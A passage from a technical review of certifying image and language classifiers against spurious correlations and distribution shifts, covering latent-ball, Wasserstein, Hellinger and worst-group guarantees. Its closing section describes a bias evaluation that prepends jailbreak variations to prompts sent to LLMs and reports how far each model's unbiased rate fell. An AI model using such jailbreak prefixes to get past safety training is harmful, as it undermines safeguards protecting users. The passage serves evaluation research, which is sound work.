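| Digits, shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Digits, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

Changes that move the digit were much harder to certify than changes in brightness. When an image has no proof, the classifier may get it wrong somewhere in the ball, or the verifier may have run out of time. Despite the paper's title, software produced all these shifts from ordinary test images.

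The training method also affected how many images could be certified. On sheared digits with δ = 0.1, Wu and colleagues certified 62.4% of correctly classified images after ordinary training and 86.6% after training on the generator's own images. They certified only 37.0% after invariant risk minimisation, a method that aims to remove reliance on spurious features. Ordinary testing would have missed this weakness, because the network's accuracy on generated images was 78.7%, close to the 79.5% of an adversarially trained network for which 73.8% were certified.

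A small benchmark of sheared digits, dist_shift_2023, comes from this line of work and was still in use in the 2026 verification competition. Ladner and colleagues list it among the benchmarks attempted by ACT, the tool that placed tenth.

### A background swap as a ball of latent codes

In principle, a background swap fits this form. For a photograph of a waterbird on a lake, the set S(x) would contain the same bird in front of every lake, beach and forest that the generator can produce. The generator must preserve the bird, or at least every feature that determines its label. Training it would require pairs of pictures showing the same bird in different places. Photographers rarely have such pairs, but a program that cuts out birds and pastes them onto new backgrounds, like the one used to create Waterbirds, can produce as many as needed.

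Without pairs, a generator has to learn from the overall difference between lake pictures and forest pictures. Most forest pictures contain landbirds, so it may change the bird along with the background. S(x) would then include images whose correct label is "landbird", and a network that recognises birds by their shape would fail verification.

A pixel mask m, as in the previous section, prevents this. Let h(z) be a generator that draws only backgrounds. The set of images

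(1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ h(z), for ‖z‖ ≤ δ,

keeps the bird exactly the same at any radius. It also avoids the conflict between masked certificates for two birds, provided h never draws a bird.

The ball would have to be large to cover most of a generator's outputs. If the codes follow a standard normal distribution with k coordinates, their typical length is √k, so the radius would have to be about 7 for a generator with 50 coordinates. The largest radius in the table above is 0.5. This comparison is rough because each generator has its own scale, but current deterministic methods seem far from certifying a varied set of backgrounds. Latent smoothing can reach larger radii if the votes remain nearly unanimous.

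A certificate can also miss the rarest backgrounds if its radius is too small. In an example from *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a generator learned to switch the background of handwritten digits between blue and red. Over a grid of codes, half of its images were red and half were blue, as in its training data. Suppose a generator instead learns the Waterbirds proportions, with 5% of waterbirds on land, and one standard normal coordinate z controls the background. Values of z below 1.64 might then produce water and values above 1.64 land. A certificate for every z between −1.5 and 1.5 would cover 87% of the generator's output but no waterbirds on land. Training the generator on equal numbers of waterbirds on water and on land would move the boundary to 0, so even a small ball around 0 would include land.

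A poor generator is easier to notice when a proof fails than when it succeeds. When a proof fails, the verifier may return a generated image that the network misclassifies, and Wu and colleagues suggest that people look at such images to decide whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. A successful proof produces no such image. If the generator can't generate forests, the certificate is still true, but it doesn't cover how the network behaves in forests. The best check is to take real photographs of waterbirds on land and measure how closely the generator can reproduce them within the certified radius. But this requires pictures from the rare group, so someone must already suspect the shortcut.

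Methods without a generator can also copy the training correlation. Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, find the 500 training images nearest to x and add noise mainly in the directions in which these neighbours differ. The certified region is an ellipsoid that is long in those directions. For detecting smiles in photographs of faces, certified accuracy was 92% at σ = 0.5, compared with 45% for ordinary Gaussian smoothing. The comparison favours the new method because it scales the noise by the variation among neighbours, so the same σ doesn't mean equally large changes in both methods.

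If nearly all of a waterbird's neighbours are on water, the ellipsoid will extend only a short way towards forest backgrounds. Niazi and colleagues tested a related problem by removing all faces with a certain attribute, such as eyeglasses, from the training data and then certifying faces that had it. Certified accuracy fell, most clearly for eyeglasses, high cheekbones and the absence of a beard. These certificates cover only the kind of variation found among faces without the attribute, applied to faces that have it, so they don't prove that putting on glasses leaves the prediction unchanged.

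The theorem also doesn't match the system in use, because the proof keeps the original image's noise distribution throughout the ellipsoid, whereas a deployed system would look up new neighbours for an altered image and use different noise.

### Certificates over named attributes

A more direct approach is to choose an attribute and certify that changing it doesn't affect the prediction. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) presents a testing tool that can find shortcuts but can't prove that none exist. The tool edits one feature at a time in a generator's latent space and reports a spurious correlation if changing an irrelevant feature strongly affects the prediction.

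Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, use a generator whose code includes a list of yes-or-no concepts. They repeatedly generate and classify an image, flipping each concept with probability ρ each time, and take a vote. The certificate gives the number of concepts that can change without altering the result. With ρ = 0.1, certification requires more than 94.4% of the votes for a change in any one concept and more than 99.4% for any two.

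This method could certify a background concept, but the concepts used for the bird dataset describe the birds themselves, and changing them can change the correct label. The certificates also apply to generated images, so certifying a photograph requires a latent code that reproduces it well. For a single yes-or-no attribute, smoothing is unnecessary because a program can generate both versions and classify them. That proves the result for only one lake and one forest, and covering others again requires a ball of codes.

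Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, need no generator. They certify CLIP, a model that maps images and texts to vectors of length 1, called embeddings, and chooses the class whose text embedding has the largest inner product with the image embedding. Two prompts, such as "a photo of gyoza" and "a photo of gyoza on a plate", define a plane. The method rotates the part of the image embedding that lies in this plane by an angle θ and keeps the rest fixed. The difference between the scores of two classes is then

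A cos θ + B sin θ + C,

with constants that are easy to compute. Solving for its zeros gives the exact angles at which the prediction can change. For one picture of gyoza, making it more triangular changed the prediction to "samosa" after 77% of the way.

The calculation is exact for embeddings, but a real change of background may move the image's embedding along a different path. Yang and colleagues compared their paths with paths fitted to sequences of photographs by measuring the share of each path on which the prediction stays the same. For background changes, the average difference was 3.2 percentage points on pets but 14.9 on aircraft, where a simple baseline that blends two images did slightly better. They ordered the photographs with the model under test, so the comparison isn't fully independent.

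Yang and colleagues also give a certificate that allows for a mismatch of up to δ between matching image and text embeddings. It requires the score difference to exceed δ‖u_c − u_c′‖, where u_c and u_c′ are the text embeddings of the two classes. The image embedding has length 1, so the score difference cannot exceed ‖u_c − u_c′‖. A certificate is therefore possible only if δ is below 1, which means every matching image and text must have a cosine similarity above 0.5. They tried several values of δ but did not measure the true mismatch.

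The proof does not cover CLIP's image encoder, which turns pixels into an embedding. Suppose the encoder has learned to rely on backgrounds and gives a photograph of a waterbird in a forest nearly the same embedding as a landbird. Rotating the embedding of a picture of a waterbird on a lake towards the word "forest" may never reach the forest photograph's embedding, so the network can be certified for the change of background and still misclassify the real photograph.

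## Certifying accuracy over a range of shifted distributions

To certify a photograph against a change of background, someone has to describe the change with a mask, a formula or a generator. But no single photograph contains a spurious correlation. The link between ducks and lakes is a matter of how often the two appear together, so it belongs to a population of photographs, and a shortcut fails when that population changes. On this view, the guarantee should be about populations too:

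for every distribution Q with D(P, Q) ≤ ρ, the model's accuracy on Q is at least a.

Here P is the distribution of the test data, D is a distance between distributions, and a is the guaranteed accuracy. The model may misclassify any particular image, as long as its accuracy is at least a. The main advantage of this approach is that nobody has to identify the spurious feature in advance.

The shifts that the guarantee covers depend on the distance D. The Wasserstein distance measures how far images have to move to turn one population into another, while the Hellinger distance measures how much the frequencies of images change.

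### Measuring how far images move

Suppose we pair the images of P with those of Q. The Wasserstein distance between P and Q is the average distance between paired images, under the pairing that makes this average smallest. If a new camera moves every image by 0.2, the Wasserstein distance is at most 0.2. The same bound holds if the camera moves a tenth of the images by 2 and leaves the rest unchanged.

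Certificates of this kind for neural networks go back to Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*. They bound the average loss instead of the accuracy. Changing an example z₀ into z has a cost c(z, z₀), which is the squared Euclidean distance between the images, or infinity if the label changes. For every γ ≥ 0,

worst average loss within distance ρ ≤ γρ + average over z₀ of max_z [ℓ(z) − γc(z, z₀)].

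In the last term, an adversary alters each example to raise the loss ℓ, with a penalty of γ per unit of cost. The formula replaces a search over all distributions with one search per example. The bound is valid only if each search finds the maximum, so Sinha and colleagues require a smooth network and a large γ. The expression in brackets then has a single peak, which gradient steps can find. ReLU networks are not smooth enough for this method. A large γ also makes the bound grow quickly with ρ, which limits the method to small or moderate shifts.

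On artificial data, the certificate was almost tight near the radius achieved in training. However, the plotted certificates omit the statistical error term for having only a sample from P, and Sinha and colleagues concede that the full bounds may be too large for security-critical use.

### Adding noise instead of requiring smoothness

Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, obtained a guarantee for any network by randomising its input. Their model adds noise to each image once and classifies the result. It takes no vote, unlike the smoothing of individual images described earlier. If the Wasserstein distance between P and Q is at most ε, the model's accuracy on Q differs from its accuracy on P by at most ψ(ε). For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ,

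ψ(ε) = erf(ε/(2√2σ)) = 2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1.

The proof has three steps:

1. Take a pairing whose average distance is at most ε. The metric sets the distance between examples with different labels to infinity, so partners always have the same label.
2. Noise turns two partners at distance d into two overlapping clouds of noisy images. The model's accuracy on one cloud can differ from its accuracy on the other by at most the share of a cloud outside the overlap, which is ψ(d).
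3. Average over all pairs. Because ψ rises more and more slowly, the average of ψ(d) is at most ψ of the average distance, and therefore at most ψ(ε).

Certifying a whole population this way takes about as many samples as ordinary smoothing needs for one image. Kumar and colleagues did it in about 25 seconds, using 100,000 samples at 99.9% confidence. The guarantee also covers attackers who leave well-protected images alone and make larger changes to the vulnerable ones, as long as the average change stays within ε.

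If the class proportions differ between P and Q, every pairing must match some examples with different labels. The distance between such examples is infinite, so the Wasserstein distance is too. Certificates of this kind therefore don't cover a hospital where a larger share of patients have pneumonia, even if its X-ray machines are identical. They can cover a change in the correlation between label and background, but only if the class proportions stay the same.

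### Colour, hue and saturation

For transformations whose parameters add up when applied one after another, such as brightness offsets, the distance between two images can be the size of the parameter that turns one into the other, rather than a difference in pixel values. If no transformation turns one image into the other, the distance is infinite.

Kumar and colleagues certified CIFAR-10 classifiers for three such transformations. A colour shift multiplies each of the red, green and blue channels by 2 raised to that channel's parameter, then rescales the image so that its largest value is 1. With noise of σ = 10 on these parameters, as in one of their models, doubling the red in every image before rescaling can lower accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. A combined change in saturation and brightness has two parameters, and uniform noise between 0 and a on each gives ψ(ε) = min(ε/a,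 1). With a = 12, an average shift of 1 lowers accuracy by at most 8.3 percentage points.

For hue, the guarantee is equally strong at every distance. Hue is an angle on the colour wheel, and the randomised model rotates it by an angle drawn uniformly from the full circle. An image and its hue-shifted copy therefore produce the same distribution of noisy images, so ψ is zero. The best certified accuracy was 87.9% for hue shifts of any size. Kumar and colleagues used a similar method for colour shifts. They kept one randomly chosen channel, scaled it to a maximum of 1 and set the other two to zero, which gave a certified accuracy of 87.1% for every colour shift.

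Like the certificate against tints described earlier, these results rule out a colour shortcut. Rotating the hue of each image by an angle that depends on its class would not change the randomised model's accuracy. But when colour is a core feature, as in telling ripe tomatoes from unripe ones, the same randomisation removes information the model needs.

For the other transformations, the certified accuracy at small shifts was often higher than the measured accuracy of an undefended network. That comparison used random shifts, and an adversary could have lowered the undefended network's accuracy further. Kumar and colleagues note that fixed distance functions may not suit more complex changes, such as weather or facial expressions. The same problem applies to changes of background.

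### Shortcuts too faint to see

Pixel distance works well when the shortcut changes an image's pixels only slightly. Kumar and colleagues tested this with "unlearnable" datasets, in which someone adds a faint perturbation to every image before releasing it. A network trained on these images scores well on other perturbed images but badly on clean ones. People may add the perturbation to keep private photographs from being used for training, but it acts as a deliberate spurious feature.

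If each perturbation has an ℓ2 size of at most ε, the Wasserstein distance between the altered and clean populations is also at most ε. The theorem then guarantees that a randomised model's accuracy on clean images is within ψ(ε) of its accuracy on altered ones. With σ = 0.4, for example, perturbations of size 0.1 can change accuracy by at most 10 percentage points.

Kumar and colleagues had to modify the original attack to fit the theorem. They limited the ℓ2 size of each perturbation and created the perturbations with a fixed network, which kept the altered images independent of one another. Undefended networks still had high accuracy on altered images and low accuracy on clean ones. The randomised networks had similar accuracy on both, even when the perturbations were large, but both accuracies were substantially lower than without the noise. The guarantee thus made it possible to assess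 how the model would perform without the shortcut, using only images that contained it.

### Changing backgrounds in pixel space

A new background is a far larger change. If it alters half of the values in a 224 by 224 colour image by 0.3 each, the image moves by an ℓ2 distance of about 82. With σ = 1, a guaranteed loss below 10 points requires a Wasserstein distance below 0.25. Changing the backgrounds of a share s of the images moves the population by about 82s, unless some other pairing is cheaper. The guarantee therefore covers a change in only

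0.25/82 ≈ 0.3%

of the images, or about 15 of the 4,795 in the Waterbirds training set.

Raising the share of birds on the "wrong" background from 5% to 50% changes 45% of the images, for an average distance of 37. Guaranteeing an accuracy loss below 10 points would require σ of about 147, although pixel values range only from 0 to 1.

Much of the problem comes from the third step of the proof. An average distance of 0.25 could mean that a few images move by 82 or that every image moves by 0.25, and the bound has to allow for the second case, which is much worse. If we know that the backgrounds of only 10% of the images change, we can bound the loss without using noise or a pixel distance. Accuracy falls by at most 10 percentage points, even if the model goes from right to wrong on all of those images. Counting images therefore allows more than 30 times as many changed backgrounds for the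 same guaranteed loss.

### Measuring how much frequencies change

The Hellinger distance also ignores pixel distance and compares only probabilities. For a population divided into parts with shares p_i under P and q_i under Q,

H² = 1 − Σ √(p_i q_i).

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no images in common. For continuous distributions, an integral over densities replaces the sum.

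Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, used this distance to bound a model's loss on every Q within a given H of P. The bound requires only the loss's mean and variance on P and its largest possible value. Because it treats the model as a black box, it doesn't depend on the number of layers or require added noise. The frequencies of inputs and labels may both change, in any combination. For example, a move from the NIH's pneumonia prevalence of 1.2% to Mount Sinai's 34.2% is infinitely far in the metric of Kumar and colleagues. Its Hellinger distance is only 0.36 if sick patients otherwise look the same at both hospitals, and so do healthy patients.

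The derivation treats the square roots of two probability densities as vectors of length 1. The cosine of the angle θ between them is 1 − H². For classification error, the result of Weber and colleagues simplifies to

error on Q ≤ sin²(φ + θ), where sin²φ is the error on P,

as long as φ + θ is at most 90 degrees. A shift can thus turn the distribution towards the model's mistakes by at most the angle θ. When H is 0, the bound equals the error on P.

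Because the method needs only test results, it scales easily. Weber and colleagues computed bounds for EfficientNet-B7, a large image classifier, on ImageNet and for BERT on Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, among others. The bounds account for the limited size of the test set and hold with 99% confidence. To compare them with real losses, they generated 100,000 random changes in the class proportions of the CIFAR-10 and Yelp data, sometimes adding classes the model had never seen. The bounds held but were clearly pessimistic. Random changes rarely produce the worst case, and the bounds also have to cover other kinds of shift.

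Weber and colleagues also compared their bound with two Wasserstein certificates on artificial data from a mixture of Gaussians. One of these, by Sinha and colleagues, soon became vacuous as the shift grew. Both loosened in larger networks, while the Hellinger bound hardly changed. However, the comparison favors the Hellinger distance because Gaussian distributions still overlap after a small shift. The distributions of photographs from two different cameras may not overlap at all, in which case H is 1 and the bound is vacuous.

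Weber and colleagues tested the bound on a classifier that relied on a spurious correlation. The classifier had to separate digits 0 to 4, which were green in the training data, from digits 5 to 9, which were red. It learned to do so by colour and failed when the colours were swapped. The researchers then mixed original and recoloured digits in various proportions. When a share γ of the digits are originals, the mixture's Hellinger distance from the training distribution is √(1 − √γ). The bound was quite tight on these mixtures.

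The bound is tight here because the model relies entirely on the shortcut. If the classifier makes no errors on the original digits, φ is zero and the guaranteed accuracy is exactly γ. If it is also wrong on every recoloured digit, its true accuracy is γ too. A perfect classifier that used only the shape of the digits would get the same guarantee, but its true accuracy would stay at 100%.

### A partial shortcut

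Most models that use a shortcut also use some core features. Suppose a model is 99% accurate where background and label agree, which is 95% of the data, and 60% accurate where they disagree. Its overall accuracy is

0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 60% = 97.05%.

Now let the share of disagreeing images rise while the images within each group stay the same. For an equal split, the true accuracy is the average of 99% and 60%, or 79.5%. The Hellinger distance follows from the group shares:

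H² = 1 − √(0.95 × 0.5) − √(0.05 × 0.5) = 0.153, so H = 0.39.

The angles are φ = 9.9° for the original error of 2.95% and θ = 32.1° for the shift. The error after the shift is therefore at most sin²(φ + θ) = sin²(42.0°) = 44.7%, which guarantees an accuracy of at least 55.3%. Counting images gives a similar limit. The shift moves 45% of the probability from one group to the other, so accuracy can't fall below 97.05% − 45% = 52.05%.

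The table repeats the calculation for other shares, leaving out sampling error.

| Images where background and label disagree | Hellinger distance | True accuracy | Hellinger guarantee | Guarantee from counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.07 | 95.1% | 92.9% | 92.1% |
| 20% | 0.17 | 91.2% | 84.1% | 82.1% |
| 50% | 0.39 | 79.5% | 55.3% | 52.1% |
| 95% | 0.75 | 62.0% | 7.6% | 7.1% |

For a modest shift, such as doubling the disagreeing share from 5% to 10%, both guarantees are close enough to the true accuracy to be useful. At an equal split, the accuracy they guarantee is barely better than guessing between two classes. When the correlation reverses, they are vacuous, even though the model still classifies 62% of the images correctly.

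Better mathematics can't close this gap, because the Hellinger guarantee is already exact under its assumptions. Some distribution at H = 0.39 does reduce the accuracy to 55.3%, by making every misclassified image about 15 times as common and every correctly classified one a little over half as common as before. The real shift instead makes all images in the disagreeing group ten times as common, including the 60% that the model classifies correctly. *Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts* (2024), which certifies how a model performs across a network of data holders, describes its bounds as optimal in a similar sense, meaning that with enough data, an adversary can choose a distribution as bad as the bound.

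### Comparing models by their worst case

These guarantees depend on the model only through its overall accuracy on P, so two models with the same accuracy on P get the same guarantees even if only one of them uses the background. A model that was 97.05% accurate in both groups would have the same guarantees as the one in the table, but it would stay 97.05% accurate at every split.

The guaranteed accuracy can be higher for a model that uses the shortcut than for one that doesn't. At H = 0.39, a model that ignores the background and is 96% accurate in both groups has a guaranteed accuracy of 52.4%, compared with 55.3% for the model that partly relies on the background. After the shift to an equal split between the groups, their true accuracies are 96% and 79.5%, respectively.

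*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016) proves a general result of this kind for f-divergences, a family of measures that includes the squared Hellinger distance. If we count errors and choose the model with the lowest worst-case error over such a set of distributions, we get the model with the lowest ordinary error on P. Selecting models by the certificate would therefore give no more protection against shortcuts than selecting them by average test accuracy.

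The guarantee is still valid and useful. An operator who can show that the population will shift by no more than a small H has a lower bound on accuracy, whether or not the model uses a shortcut, and doesn't need to identify the feature responsible. That can matter more than choosing the best model, for example when the only available model belongs to someone else and its weights are secret.

### Knowing the size of the shift

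The operator still has to justify the radius. In the example, H was easy to compute because we knew the group shares and assumed that nothing else changed. For real images, Weber and colleagues describe estimating the Hellinger distance from data as largely an open problem. *ODD* (2025) notes that divergences between distributions are hard to estimate, so theoretical bounds rarely lead directly to an estimate of accuracy on new data. The decision to deploy the model may also come before any sample from the new population exists.

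The type of distance matters as much as its size. The Hellinger distance suits a correlation shift but gives no guarantee once the new images look different from all the old ones. The Wasserstein distance can cover new appearances, but only those close to the old ones in the chosen metric. Neither is well suited to a case like the Indiana X-rays, which combined both kinds of shift.

More information about the errors improves the guarantee more than a better distance does. *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (2022) combines the Hellinger distance with a division of the population into subpopulations. In the example above, the worst-group accuracy is 60%, so accuracy is at least 60% on every mixture of the two groups, and no distance is needed to show this. The Hellinger guarantee falls below 60% once about 45% of the images disagree.

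## Guarantees when the affected groups are known

When the spurious feature is already known, a guarantee does not require a distance between distributions. Measuring accuracy separately in each group is enough, because accuracy on any future mix of the same groups cannot fall below the lowest group accuracy. On this view, a statistical guarantee over known groups is the most useful protection against a shortcut. It requires no mask or generator and works for a network of any size.

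### The floor for every mixture

Let P_g be the distribution of images in group g, and a_g the model's accuracy on it. If only the proportions of the groups change, the new population is a mixture Q = Σ q_g P_g, where the shares q_g are at least 0 and add up to 1. The accuracy on Q is then

Σ q_g a_g ≥ Σ q_g · min_g a_g = min_g a_g.

No higher floor holds for every mixture, because Q could consist of the worst group alone.

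This floor also ranks models sensibly. Unlike the Hellinger guarantee, it is higher for the model with 96% accuracy in both groups than for the model with 99% in one group and 60% in the other.

In practice, we know each group's accuracy only from a sample. If a model gets a share â_g of n independent test images from group g right, Hoeffding's inequality gives

a_g ≥ â_g − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ.

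If a model classifies 60% of 100 images from a group correctly, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of about 48% on its true accuracy for that group, at 95% confidence. With the same measured accuracy on 1,000 images, the bound is about 56%, and bringing it within one percentage point of the measured accuracy takes about 15,000 images. Hoeffding's inequality is simple but conservative; the exact binomial calculation gives a bound of 51% for 60 correct answers out of 100.

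The lowest of these floors is a valid floor for the worst group, with no correction needed for the number of groups. It can be too high only if the floor for the truly worst group is too high, which happens with probability at most 5%.

A small group can determine the worst-group guarantee even if the model makes no mistakes on it. The validation set in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) has only 13 waterbirds on land. If a model classifies all 13 correctly, the exact one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on its accuracy for this group is 79%. This calculation assumes that nobody used these images to choose the model.

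### When the groups are wrong or change

The guarantee assumes that the groups are the right ones and that the distribution of images within each group stays the same. Suppose nine-tenths of the pictures of waterbirds on land show broadleaf forest, where a model is 95% accurate, and the rest show bamboo forest, where it is 45% accurate. Its accuracy on the whole group is 90%. If all future pictures in this group show bamboo, accuracy falls to 45%, below the supposed minimum of 90%. The groups were too coarse, so a change in the proportions of two hidden subgroups changed the distribution within a group.

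Finer groups would prevent this, but the number of labelled images they require grows quickly. Two labels and ten yes-or-no features define 2,048 groups, so testing 1,000 images in each takes about two million labelled images. Le and colleagues point out that labelling groups requires prior knowledge of the spurious feature and a lot of work. People can't label some features by eye, such as the frequency patterns in an image that networks sometimes rely on.

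A new camera or a new hospital can change every group at once, even if the labels and the named feature are correct. Without a limit on this change, accuracy could fall to zero. The floor also does not apply to a group with no test examples, such as the cancerous skin lesions with a coloured patch, which were missing from the data discussed earlier.

### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains a network for worst-group performance. Sagawa and colleagues replaced the average training loss with the highest average loss of any group:

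minimise over θ the value of max_g (average loss of network θ on group g).

The algorithm gives each group a weight. At every step, it multiplies the weight of the current example's group by the exponential of a small constant times the loss, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. It then updates the network in proportion to the group's weight, so groups with high losses influence training more. This takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. Every training image needs a group label, but the network doesn't need one to classify new images.

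Minimising the worst-group loss instead of the average loss is not enough by itself, because a large network can fit every training image, and zero loss on every image minimises both. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces in which hair colour is the label and gender is the spurious feature, ordinary training and group DRO both reached only 41.1% accuracy on the worst group of the test set.

Sagawa and colleagues therefore prevented the network from fitting the training data perfectly, by stopping training early or by increasing the usual penalty on large weights. For Waterbirds, they made this penalty 10,000 times as strong. The table shows the original worst-group test accuracies on Waterbirds, in per cent.

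| Setting | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| Strong penalty and group adjustment | – | 90.5 |
| Best settings from a wider search | 63.7 | 91.4 |

With the strong penalty, no network could fit all the training images, and ordinary training fit the smallest group poorly. Its accuracy on the worst group was 35.7% even on the training images, compared with 97.5% for group DRO.

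The group adjustment adds C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training images in the group. With C = 2, the best value on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the largest group. The error term in Hoeffding's inequality also shrinks in proportion to 1/√n_g, so the adjusted loss resembles an upper confidence bound. But Sagawa and colleagues tuned C on validation data, so a low adjusted loss is not a guarantee. The adjustment also lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

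A simpler method samples every group equally often. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds, but only 64.8% on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which negation words are a shortcut for the label "contradiction". Ordinary training reached 66.4% on MultiNLI and group DRO reached 77.7%. Equal sampling gives every group the same weight even if some groups are harder to learn.

Group DRO can't make up for groups missing from the training data. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* reports that Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 82.2% to 27.6% when the training set contained no birds on the "wrong" background.

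### Results in 2025 and 2026

Later methods have improved on group DRO, though often by little. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) trains a network in the ordinary way, then retrains only its last layer on data with equal numbers from each group. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) lists accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group as 92.9% for DFR and 73.2% for ordinary training. The ordinary network must therefore have learned to recognise the birds fairly well, even though its last layer relied too much on the background.

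Luo and colleagues also list 93.0% for DDB, a 2025 method that generates images that break the correlation. Their own method needs no group labels. It clusters the training images, generates more images like those in the small clusters, and reaches 89.5%. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports 92.5% for GRSSL, which uses group labels.

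The highest worst-group accuracies come from larger pretrained networks. *A²* (2026) uses DINOv2, a family of vision networks trained on unlabelled images. With whole images as input, worst-group accuracy rose from 72.7% for the version with 21 million parameters to 92.8% for the one with 1.1 billion.

| Method | Network | Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| SAGE | ResNet-50 | 89.5% |
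| GRSSL | ResNet-50 | 92.5% |
| DFR | ResNet-50 | 92.9% |
| DDB | ResNet-50 | 93.0% |
| DFR | ViT-B, 86 million parameters | 94.0% |
| DINOv2, centre of the image only | ViT-G, 1.1 billion parameters | 94.9% |
| A², two networks combined | ViT-S and ViT-G | 95.3% |

Part of this progress is specific to the dataset. *A²* notes that the birds tend to be near the centre of the image, so cropping removes background without losing the bird. Cropping would help less with photographs in which the animal can be anywhere.

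The differences are also small compared with the sampling error. Sagawa and colleagues give a standard error of 1.1 percentage points for their 91.4%, which implies about 650 test images in the worst group. The 95% lower confidence bound from Hoeffding's inequality is then 4.8 points below the measured accuracy, and the exact binomial bound is about two points below. Researchers have compared methods on this test set since 2019, so the best published scores are probably somewhat too high.

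Results are lower when the test backgrounds are new. In the version of MetaShift that Luo and colleagues use, the training images show cats with sofas and beds and dogs with benches and bikes, but all test images show the animals with shelves. Worst-group accuracy was 64.2% with ordinary training, 72.8% with DFR, 79.1% with SAGE, and a reported 81.7% with GRSSL. The mixture guarantee doesn't apply to this test set because no mix of the training groups contains images with shelves.

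### Allowing some change within groups

A guarantee can also allow for limited change within the groups. *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* starts from an identity for the Hellinger distance H. If groups have shares p_i before the shift and q_i after it, then

1 − H²(P, Q) = Σ √(p_i q_i) (1 − H²(P_i, Q_i)).

The factor √(p_i q_i) measures how much the proportions change, and the factor in brackets measures how much group i itself changes. The certificate is the highest error that any combination of these two changes can cause for a given total distance.

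The paper considers only new populations in which the label is independent of a protected attribute such as sex. For bird pictures, this would mean that waterbirds make up the same share of pictures with land backgrounds as of those with water backgrounds, so the background no longer predicts the label. By the identity, the nearest such population is at a Hellinger distance of 0.30 from the Waterbirds training set. A certificate for a smaller distance would cover only populations that still have the spurious correlation.

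The main experiments used small networks on data about people. In the Adult dataset, the task is to predict from 14 attributes whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the protected attribute is sex. The table shows the highest possible error, in per cent, for a trained network with an overall error of 14.8% and for a hypothetical network with that same error in every group.

| Hellinger distance | Only proportions change: trained | Only proportions change: equal errors | Groups also change: trained | Groups also change: equal errors |
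|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18.2 | 14.8 | 27.4 | 26.6 |
| 0.3 | 29.7 | 14.8 | 55.9 | 55.3 |
| 0.5 | 39.7 | 14.8 | 82.8 | 82.4 |

If only the group proportions change, the network with equal errors across groups gets a clearly better guarantee. The bound is then exact, apart from sampling error, and random shifts in the experiments often came close to it. If the distribution within each group may also change, the two networks get almost the same guarantee, because the worst shift makes misclassified people more common within each group, which hurts both networks about equally.

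A separate limit on the change within each group preserves more of the difference. Suppose each group may move by a Hellinger distance of at most h, while the proportions may change freely. With the error formula from the previous section, the guaranteed accuracy is

min_g cos²(φ_g + θ), where sin²φ_g is the error in group g and cos θ = 1 − h²,

as long as φ_g + θ is at most 90 degrees for every group.

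| Change allowed within each group (h) | Floor for the model with 99% and 60% | Floor for the model with 96% in both groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 96.0% |
| 0.05 | 53.0% | 92.8% |
| 0.1 | 45.9% | 88.7% |
| 0.2 | 32.1% | 78.3% |
| 0.3 | 19.6% | 65.4% |

The model that ignores the background has a much better guarantee at every distance. But even a small change within groups weakens the guarantee substantially, and h is as hard to justify as any other limit on the Hellinger distance.

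### Statistical certificates for language models

The same approach works for language models, because it needs only their answers. In a question about programming, for example, the sex of the programmer should not affect the answer, so it is a spurious feature. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, test pairs of prompts that differ only in such an attribute:

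1. Take a fixed pair of prompts, such as one about a man and one about a woman in the same profession.
2. Draw a random prefix and put it in front of both.
3. Send both prompts to the model, and let an automatic detector decide whether the two answers show bias.
4. Repeat this with 50 prefixes, and compute a 95% confidence interval for the probability of an unbiased result.

Only the prefix is random, so each certificate covers one pair of prompts and one way of generating prefixes. Some prefixes were random strings of tokens, and others were random variations on known jailbreaks, which are texts that bypass a model's safety training.

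Chaudhary and colleagues tested nine language models. The table shows results for four of them on 250 prompt pairs about gender and professions. The intervals are averages over the pairs.

| Model | Unbiased without a prefix | Interval with random tokens | Interval with jailbreak variations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 93–100% | 92–100% |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 92–100% | 80–96% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 92–100% | 60–83% |
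| Mistral 7B | 100.0% | 92–100% | 22–42% |

The four models would have looked almost equal in ordinary testing without prefixes. The intervals for random tokens are nearly identical because they mostly reflect the sample size. Even if all 50 results are unbiased, the lower bound is 92.9%. A lower bound of 99% would take about 370 results, all unbiased.

The guarantee applies to the detector's verdict, which agreed with human judgement in 76% of cases. A model that refuses to answer also counts as unbiased. The guarantee covers only an average over prefixes, so a user may still find a prefix that reliably produces biased answers. If a harmful prefix comes up 1% of the time, a sample of 50 prefixes has about a 60% chance of missing it.

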